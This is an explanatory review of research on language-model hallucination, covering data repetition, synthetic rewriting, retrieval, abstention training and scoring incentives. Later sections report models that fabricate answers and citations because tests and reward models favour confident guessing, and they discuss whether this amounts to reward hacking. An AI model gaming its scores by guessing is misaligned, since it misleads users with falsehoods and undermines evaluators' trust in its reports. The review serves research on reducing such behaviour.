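The usual way to get more training out of a small corpus is to repeat it. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% were copies of a small sample. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times reduced the performance of a model with 800 million parameters to about that of a model half its size. Far fewer or far more repetitions did less damage. The researchers suspect that in the middle range the model can memorise the sample but uses much of its capacity to do so.

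Repeated training text most harmed the model's ability to copy text from the prompt. When it made up 3% of the training data, performance on a copying test fell as much as if the model had been shrunk to a third of its size. The effect on general held-out loss was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most 15%.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated the whole corpus instead of a small part and reached a more reassuring conclusion. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They summarised the value of repetition as follows:

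effective data = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is about 15. Four passes are then worth about 3.7U tokens of fresh text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5U. No number of passes is worth more than 16U.

This formula allows repetition to become useless but never harmful, and later studies have corrected it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs. They treated repeated tokens as fresh ones and then added a penalty for overfitting, which in its simplest form is

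penalty = P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, and so does halving the corpus. A more detailed version of the formula, in which each extra pass over the corpus does more harm than the last, fits better. Strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, reduced P by about 70%.

Lovelace and colleagues also used each formula to choose a model size and number of epochs for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs. Their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and the resulting model predicted held-out text better.

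Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass is worth 87–102% as much as fresh text. On a corpus of fixed size, however, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass, which is overfitting in the strict sense. Repeating one part of the corpus several times before moving to the next was also worse than spreading the repeats out.

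These studies trained models from scratch, and the smallest corpus Lovelace and colleagues used had 50 million tokens, over a hundred times the length of a staff handbook. The formulas can't be used to calculate how many passes over a handbook are safe for a pre-trained model. However, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that repeating a specialised corpus too often made loss rise in fine-tuning as well as in pre-training.

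Mixing the corpus with general text reduces the risk of overfitting. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes a model whose pre-training data included 5% text about music, repeated more than 33 times. When the researchers later fine-tuned the model on the same text, it overfitted less than a model that had not been pre-trained on it. They attribute the difference to the general text, which kept the model from memorising the music corpus.

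*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating examples worked better than adding new ones when fine-tuning on long written-out reasoning. Such examples mainly teach a model how to work through a problem, so the result may not apply to learning facts. Miao and Kearns's selective repetition also reduced hallucination in some models, but it did not supply missing facts.

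Low held-out loss does not guarantee that a model can use the facts it was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed because of how the training text presented the facts, and choosing the ideal number of epochs would not fix that problem.

### Rewriting the corpus

The natural remedy is to give the model more versions of each fact. Yang, Band and colleagues did this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) for 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, prompts a language model to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then to write a new text about how two or three of them are related in that document. It repeats the second step for many pairs and triples. GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times the length of the original text.

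The researchers then continued the pre-training of Llama 3 8B on the new text and tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the documents. The base model got 39.5% right without seeing the documents, and the trained model got 56.2%. Accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text. Simple paraphrasing helped much less.

Training on the original documents made the model perform worse than the base model, even though the researchers had tuned the number of epochs and mixed in general text. They suggest that heavy training on such narrow text may have harmed the model's general command of English, and that the text contained too few versions of each fact for the model to learn much.

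This experiment also measured hallucination directly. Yang and colleagues trained both models to follow instructions and asked them to summarise the documents from the title and author alone. GPT-4 split each summary into claims and checked them against the original document. When the researchers asked for more detail, the model trained on the original documents added false claims and few important true ones. The EntiGraph model added more true claims, with only a small increase in false ones.

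Any knowledge GPT-4 added to the synthetic text can't explain the whole gain, because GPT-4 answered only 51.3% of the questions without the documents, fewer than the much smaller model trained on that text. Yang and colleagues argue that rewriting rearranges the facts. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, the synthetic text can state how A relates to C, which a model trained on the originals may never infer.

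Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, compared several kinds of rewriting on equal terms. In their method, a model proposes ways to study each document, such as making a timeline or an analogy, and then writes a text for each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of each kind of text, mixed with 10% general data. The first test asks obscure questions that Wikipedia answers, and the second asks about companies' financial reports:

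| Training text | Wikipedia questions correct | Financial questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

Here, repeating the original documents helped a little instead of doing harm, possibly because the tests differed. The base model had probably seen the Wikipedia facts in pre-training, so repetition may have made them easier to recall, whereas Yang and colleagues chose documents that models knew little about.

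The gains shrank when Lin and colleagues added more documents. Accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially when they used 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, which was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. Raising the learning rate and the share of general text restored accuracy without extra training on the articles that the questions were about.

### A model specialised on one company's software

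Many organisations have only a small set of questions and answers to train on. Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, tested this case by fine-tuning the older Llama 2 7B chat model for four epochs on 1,260 question-answer pairs about the software of Lamini, the company behind the Memory Tuning method. They trained only an adapter, equal to 1.16% of the model's parameters.

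The model answered 44% of the test questions correctly and another 38% correctly but with extra details, which together give the study's headline figure of about 80%. The rest of its answers were wrong. The test questions closely resembled the training questions, with an average similarity of 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical. On 38 harder questions, each combining two test questions, the figure was 76%. One of the model's wrong answers was that Lamini's software could process audio and video, while the reference answer was that it was not designed for video.

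The researchers then tested what the model had learned about 39 functions and settings in the software. They divided these into names that reveal their purpose, such as "cancel_job", and less common names, such as "test_cache". The tests had four stages, and a name went on to the next only if the model had passed the previous one:

| Task | Names that reveal their purpose | Uncommon names |
|---|---|---|
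| Describe what it does | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
| Name it, given a task it performs | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick it from a list of similar names | 1 of 9 | – |
| Explain how it resembles a function in another product | 0 of 1 | – |

The study reports 0% recall for uncommon names and 0% on advanced reasoning, but the first figure comes from three names and the second from one test. A model that could recall half of all uncommon names would still miss all three about one time in eight. In the reasoning test, the model wrote that Lamini's "filter_fn" and another product's ".query()" both filter data, then wrote that they had no similarity.

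The first stage provides better evidence. The model described 87% of the names that reveal their purpose and 19% of the others, which suggests that it was often guessing from the name. The third stage also suggests this, although it covers only nine names. Random guessing among five similar options would have produced about two right answers, and the model got one.

The study does not show that fine-tuning caused the false answers, because the researchers did not give the model the same tests before fine-tuning. They also did not report held-out loss, so the results can't show whether the model overfitted. They acknowledge that the dataset and model were small. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to other models, but the general pattern fits the larger experiments: a model can answer questions close to its training text without learning the facts well enough to use them elsewhere.

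### Specialised models in medicine and finance

Most well-known medical and legal models were trained on far larger collections. Yang and colleagues list medical models trained on 14.9 billion and 46.7 billion tokens and a legal model trained on 30 billion, so even the smallest collection is over 10,000 times the size of their own. Important facts usually appear in many forms in a corpus that large, but not in a single hospital's documents.

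Specialisation can reduce false answers even with a small collection of documents if the developer rewrites them as synthetic training text. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on synthetic text based on 400 medical documents. Both models answered multiple-choice questions about the documents more accurately than the original versions using retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. A model normally has to choose one of the options, so higher accuracy here also means fewer false answers.

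Han and colleagues' method combines rewritten documents with questions and explained answers. They argue that training on the documents mainly adds facts, while training on the questions also improves the model's ability to recall them. They found that adding questions about the medical documents when training on rewritten fiction improved the model's answers about the fiction. Similarly, in Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrity experiment, training on data about some people helped the model answer questions about others.

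In finance, Lin and colleagues' specialised model correctly answered more than four times as many questions as its base model. It still failed on nearly three-quarters of the questions, many of which required calculation or reasoning as well as facts.

### Training compared with retrieval

Retrieval is the main alternative to training a model on a small corpus. A retrieval system searches the corpus for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, so the model does not have to recall a fact that it saw in only one wording during training. Developers can also update the documents without retraining the model.

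In Yang and colleagues' experiment, retrieval raised the base model's accuracy from 39.5% to 60.4%, and training on synthetic text raised it to 56.2%. The search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so most of the remaining errors probably came from how the model used the text. GPT-4 got 86.1% right when it had the whole article.

Lin and colleagues compared training to an ideal form of retrieval that always supplies the right document. Their best version of Active Reading matched retrieval on the Wikipedia questions (66.3% against 65.9%) but did far worse on the financial questions (26.8% against 44.4%). They think retrieval's advantage there comes from questions that require reasoning about the facts.

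Han and colleagues report the strongest results for training over retrieval. They tested two models on fiction, medical documents and financial reports, and training beat retrieval in every case except Qwen3 8B on the financial reports. The average advantage was only 2.6% in relative terms, which is less than two percentage points on the fiction questions. To get that advantage on fiction, they trained on up to 700 million synthetic tokens, over 400 times the length of the original texts. Larger models needed less. They estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model would match retrieval with about 100 times the original amount of text, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model with about 800 times.

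Ordinary fine-tuning on a few documents is therefore a poor substitute for retrieval, although training on enough varied text can match or slightly beat retrieval. The questions in these experiments are mostly about things the documents contain, so the results provide little evidence about which method would make up fewer answers when an employee asks about a sabbatical policy that isn't in the documents.

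Combining training with retrieval worked better than either alone. Yang and colleagues' trained model reached 62.6% with retrieval, and Han and colleagues' trained models with retrieval gained an average of 9.1% over the original models with retrieval. Hernandez and colleagues' results suggest that heavy repetition in the training data could make a model worse at using retrieved text, because it damages the model's ability to copy from the prompt. Training on varied rewritten text did not appear to cause that problem in Yang's or Han's study.

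## What a model says when it does not know

Users will ask about things that neither training nor retrieval covers, such as a sabbatical policy that the company never wrote. The model hallucinates only if it answers such a question instead of abstaining. A calibrated base model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in its training text, but later training can make it more likely to abstain or to guess.

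### The best blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed an explanation of how fine-tuning sets this behaviour. Suppose the fine-tuning set includes questions about things the base model never learned. The model is slow to fit these examples, because nothing it has stored connects the question to the answer. But it can quickly reduce its loss on them by learning what sort of answer they tend to have. The best it can do while ignoring the question is

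P_unf(y) = the distribution P(y) that minimises Σ L(P(y), sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, L is the loss, and sᵢ is the target answer for example i (or, in reinforcement learning, its reward function). Because P_unf is the same for every question, Kang and colleagues call it a "blind guess". They predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

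In ordinary fine-tuning, a model that cannot tell which answer is correct minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If half of those examples have the answer B and half have C, giving B and C a probability of 50% each results in an average loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D.

The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B with TriviaQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the model did on it before fine-tuning. For TriviaQA, they counted the wrong answers in 12 attempts at each question.

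One model was fine-tuned on MMLU examples whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. A second was fine-tuned on data chosen so that the correct answer to every unfamiliar example was B or C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

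On TriviaQA, they changed the labels instead:

| Fine-tuning labels | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | A mixture, no different from familiar questions |

The last two models were trained on "I don't know" equally often, but only the one whose "I don't know" labels matched the gaps in its knowledge learned to abstain in the right places. The comparison with random labels therefore shows that practice at abstaining is not enough. A developer has to find out what a particular base model knows before writing the labels, and labels made for one model may not suit another.

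This account fits the handbook model's invented sabbatical policy. The base model has never seen the company's rules, so nearly every fine-tuning example is unfamiliar, and each one has a definite answer with a number of weeks or months in it. The model's best blind guess is therefore something that looks like a company rule. On this account, fine-tuning only on questions that the handbook answers is enough to cause the error, even if the training does not go on too long.

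Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers questions that are entirely unfamiliar to the model, but that many real questions are partly familiar. They tested it on one small model from 2023.

### How rewards change the guess

In reinforcement learning, the best blind guess is whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues added an option E to MMLU questions, which let the model abstain. The model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. For abstaining, it lost 3 points in one version and none in the other.

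With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is

2 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.75 = −1.75

That is better than abstaining at −3 and worse than abstaining at 0, so on unfamiliar questions the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained. The results on TriviaQA were similar.

More generally, an answer with probability p of being right scores an average of 2p − 3(1 − p) points, or 5p − 3. If the penalty for abstaining is 3 points, answering gives a higher average score than abstaining whenever p is above zero. If there is no penalty, answering gives a higher average score only when p is above 60%. A developer can therefore set how sure a model should be before it answers by changing the penalty for abstaining.

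This is harder with long answers, such as biographies, because someone has to check every claim. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, that learns to predict the score. Kang and colleagues found that reward models also guess when scoring unfamiliar claims. If the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data all have high scores, it gives unfamiliar claims high scores whether or not they are true, and so rewards fabrication.

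To avoid this, they trained a "conservative" reward model on answers written by the same base model. When the base model lacks knowledge, its answers are mostly false and get low scores, so the reward model learns to give low scores to anything unfamiliar. The share of true claims in biographies rose from 47% with ordinary fine-tuning to 53% with a standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For plots of films and books, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%.

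Training with the conservative reward did not reduce the number of true claims, unlike the filtering method of Becker and colleagues, which made a model refuse to write half the biographies. The model trained with this reward mostly left out details instead. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the ordinary model described a yellow, furry dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward wrote that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and much closer to the truth.

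### Unfamiliar questions and lost facts

Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new facts makes a model hallucinate because similar facts interfere with each other, not because the model learns a habit of answering. Their finding does not necessarily conflict with the results of Kang and colleagues, because the two studies examine different questions. Kaplan and colleagues count errors only on questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, while Kang and colleagues mainly look at questions that the base model could not answer.

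Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the countries of thousands of invented towns with realistic names. Afterwards, the model places Milan in Greece, and it also names a country for a town that was absent from its training data. The error about Milan comes from interference, because the new names resemble the old one. The answer about the absent town is a blind guess, which the model makes because every unfamiliar town in the fine-tuning data came with a country. Kaplan and colleagues' test would detect only the error about Milan.

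Kang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their models still answered most familiar questions correctly, whether the unfamiliar examples were labeled with real answers or "I don't know".

Self-distillation protects old facts, but Kaplan and colleagues' results don't show that it makes a model abstain more. Changing the answers of unknown examples to "I don't know" can help with both, because it changes the model's blind guess and removes the new facts that would have interfered with old ones. This may be why the model that Gekhman and colleagues trained this way did not become less accurate on the questions it answered as training continued.

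### Tests that reward guessing

Models still guess often, even if developers can train them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame this on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

If a model has not learned the birthdays of 365 people and guesses a date for each, it will get one right on average. It then scores one point more than a model that abstains on all 365, although it has also stated 364 falsehoods. Developers choose between model versions, training methods and data partly by these scores, so whatever raises the scores tends to be kept, even if nobody trains directly on the tests.

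Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests in areas such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to replies that do not help the user and 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" may score below a partly invented answer. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding hallucination tests will not help much while the main tests all favour guessing.

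*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each error loses a point, it scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. The accuracy gap had little to do with knowledge, since GPT-5-mini did slightly better (21.8% against 20.2%) when the researchers told both models to guess if unsure.

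They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining earns 0, answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. A model that follows the rule should abstain more often as the penalty rises.

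The researchers tried this on four leading models from 2025. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The last two columns below give net scores, with the one-point penalty for errors stated in the question:

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | Same, with safeguard | Net score, penalty stated | Same, with safeguard |
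|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 14 | 17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy and raised every net score, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to reject it. Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the safeguard, raising Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22. But the models still guessed too much. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

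Accuracy also rose when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, but for that test the researchers replaced the safeguard with a procedure that picked the better of two answers and never abstained, so the gain is weaker evidence for the safeguard. Most of the safeguard's benefit comes from the penalty itself, since the safeguard improved net scores even when the question did not mention the penalty.

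### Objections to the scoring argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model only computes the next token and does not choose whether to answer, so incentives can change the style of its output but cannot stop it from generating. This is a fair warning against comparing a model to a nervous student. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, which training can make more or less likely. Kang and colleagues did this by changing the reward for abstaining, and even if that changes only the style of the output, it determines whether the user reads a falsehood.

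A more serious problem is that Kalai and colleagues have not shown that scores caused existing models to guess, only that guessing improves scores. A developer can penalise errors in training regardless of what public leaderboards measure. Kang and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning is enough to produce confident guesses, without any score or reward.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for the effect of rewards in released models. Naboulsi registered predictions in advance and followed three families of open models through successive stages of training: the base model, fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and a final stage. Each model answered 900 questions about American case law, scientific papers and medical research. Some questions concerned well-known works, some concerned obscure but real ones, and some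 had no correct citation.

For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% by the final stage. Base models rarely cite anything, however, so the low starting figure isn't evidence that they are more careful. A better comparison keeps the model the same and changes the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the share rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in the models with later training and fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. Asking for a long answer, without mentioning sources, had a much smaller effect.

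Naboulsi had predicted that later training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where a real citation is hard to produce and a fake one looks just as good. That did not happen, and simple obedience to the request for citations could explain the rest. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards are responsible is "possibly, but not proven". Most of the rise came when the models learned from example answers, and fabrication then levelled off. That stage comes before developers introduce preferences and rewards, so the timing fits the blind guess better than an explanation based on rewards alone.

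### Whether scoring has changed

Scoring has only partly changed. Artificial Analysis has published a test with a net score since November 2025, and Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic used a net score in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. But their paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, still found that most popular tests gave no credit for abstaining. Its review relied largely on leaderboards from June 2025, so it may have missed later changes.

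A net score also applies the same trade-off between errors and abstentions to every question, with a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. That threshold is too high for guessing what an acronym stands for and too low for giving the load limit of a lift. A test can avoid the problem by stating the penalty in each question, but Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Classifying replies only as right, wrong or abstaining also leaves no room for a hedged answer such as "probably in autumn".

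Current models still differ widely in how often they abstain, and there is no evidence yet that net scores have made models in general abstain more often.

### Learning falsehoods from the model's own reasoning

Rewards can also teach a model specific falsehoods. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and in reinforcement learning the reward often depends only on the final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, point out that a correct answer then reinforces all the reasoning that led to it, including false statements. In their example, a model suggests that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and then correctly gives Mount Everest as its answer. Training makes the whole text more likely, including the false suggestion about Arizona.

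They trained six open models, most with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 3,609 questions at a time. One set came from TriviaQA and the other from QuALITY, a collection of articles and short books. For QuALITY, they first trained base models on the texts and on example answers. GPT-4.1-mini picked false statements out of the reasoning and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement among the four options. The score for a false statement h is

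m(h) = (average recall of h at later checkpoints) − (recall of h just before the model trained on it)

Recall is 1 if the model picks the false statement and 0 otherwise. For comparison, the researchers collected false statements from reasoning about questions they never used for training.

Recall rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for false statements in rewarded reasoning, compared with 0.17 for the others. The rise appeared in all six models and was larger on QuALITY (5.66 points) than on TriviaQA (4.01). A second pass through the training data did not generally reverse it. A common penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the increase by only about half a point.

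In the researchers' test on TriviaQA, recall rose almost equally for statements that were retracted during reasoning and those that were not, with a gap of at most 0.18 points in any model. Trying out an idea and then abandoning it is useful in mathematics, but here the abandoned ideas still influenced recall.

The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because of how the training method, GRPO, assigns credit. It weights each of several attempts at the same question by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.6, but if seven are right, each gets only about 0.4. Training therefore most strongly reinforces the reasoning behind rare right answers to hard questions, even though that reasoning may be mostly guesswork.

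GPT-4.1-mini classified between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning as containing a false statement, depending on the model and the dataset.

In another version of the test, the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above", which was the correct choice. Training made the models less likely to choose it and so reject their own earlier inventions. The share of questions on which they did so fell by 7.23 points, from about 30% to 22%.

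The multiple-choice format limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Atmakuru and Goyal stress that picking a false statement from a list does not mean a model would write it unprompted. The original four options apparently did not include the truth, since "None of the above" was correct once it was available. A rise in recall may therefore mean that the model is more likely to pick one falsehood over others, not that it has lost the right answer. As a partial check, the researchers measured how likely the model was to write each false statement in response to the original question. This likelihood also rose sharply after training on the statement, with no similar rise for the comparison statements.

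The comparison also has a weakness, because its statements came from different questions. False statements from unrewarded attempts at the same questions would have shown more clearly whether the reward was responsible.

This is one of the clearest cases in which memorising training text puts falsehoods into a model, but it does not meet the strict definition of overfitting because the models' performance on test questions improved. Over two passes, it rose by an average of 3.2% on TriviaQA and 8.9% on QuALITY. A developer who tracked only those results would see the model improving.

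### Familiar names and the default response

Researchers have also looked inside models for features that affect whether a model answers or abstains. Features are patterns in a model's internal state that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) summarises two earlier results. Ferrando and colleagues found features in Google's Gemma 2 that respond to people and things the model can recall facts about and suppress refusals. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic confirmed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025.

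On this account, the model declines to answer by default, and a familiar name suppresses that default. If someone asks about Ada Brandt, who does not appear in the training data, the model declines. The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question. Suppose the training data includes several articles about a minor politician, none of which gives her birthday. If someone asks for it, her name suppresses the refusal and the model makes up a date.

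The account explains how a little knowledge of a subject can lead a model to hallucinate when, with none, it would have refused to answer. It also suggests how training on a narrow corpus could cause hallucinations. A model trained repeatedly on a company's handbook will treat the company's name as familiar, which may suppress a refusal even when the question is about a policy the handbook leaves out. None of these studies tested this.

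Later work suggests that not every model declines by default. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, with its thinking mode off. The model answered 30% correctly and 51% wrongly, and declined the other 19%. Every question it declined was about something after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. On obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor in 1968, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never declined. It seems to have learned to refuse questions that mention a recent date rather than questions it can't answer.

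Low confidence did not reliably identify the errors either. The average token probability was about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the rest, with much overlap. Kazei found no distinct feature for making things up. When the model gave a wrong answer, it appeared to be answering in its ordinary way but without a fact to supply.

However, a direction in the model's internal state separated refusals from wrong answers before the model had written anything. It was a better predictor of which would follow than the wording of the question, by 7 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16 in Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain on these questions was too small to be reliable.

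Kazei then altered the state directly. Pushing it towards refusal made most of Qwen's wrong answers begin like a refusal, but only about a third of them became real refusals. In the rest, the model went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to start with the opening words of a refusal worked equally well. Pushing the state the other way turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers unchanged. The direction therefore controls how a reply begins, not what the model knows.

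These models are very small. Qwen3-1.7B itself graded the answers, although its grades largely agreed with those of two stronger models. Kazei also studied the refusal direction rather than the familiar-name features, so the results do not refute the earlier work. Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku may decline by default because their developers trained them to, while Qwen3-1.7B may have learned a narrower rule. That would fit Kang and colleagues' finding that a model's response to unfamiliar questions depends on the examples it saw in fine-tuning.

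Training a model to abstain may make its internal state a better guide to whether its answer will be right. In Kazei's study, the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B predicted whether it would answer correctly on PopQA and TriviaQA better than the wording of the question did, by 21 to 25 percentage points. The gains for Qwen3-1.7B were less than half as large. Llama 3's developers had found questions that the model answered confidently and wrongly, and trained it to decline them. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. The comparison covers only three models, which differ in many other ways, so it cannot show that this training caused the difference in gains.
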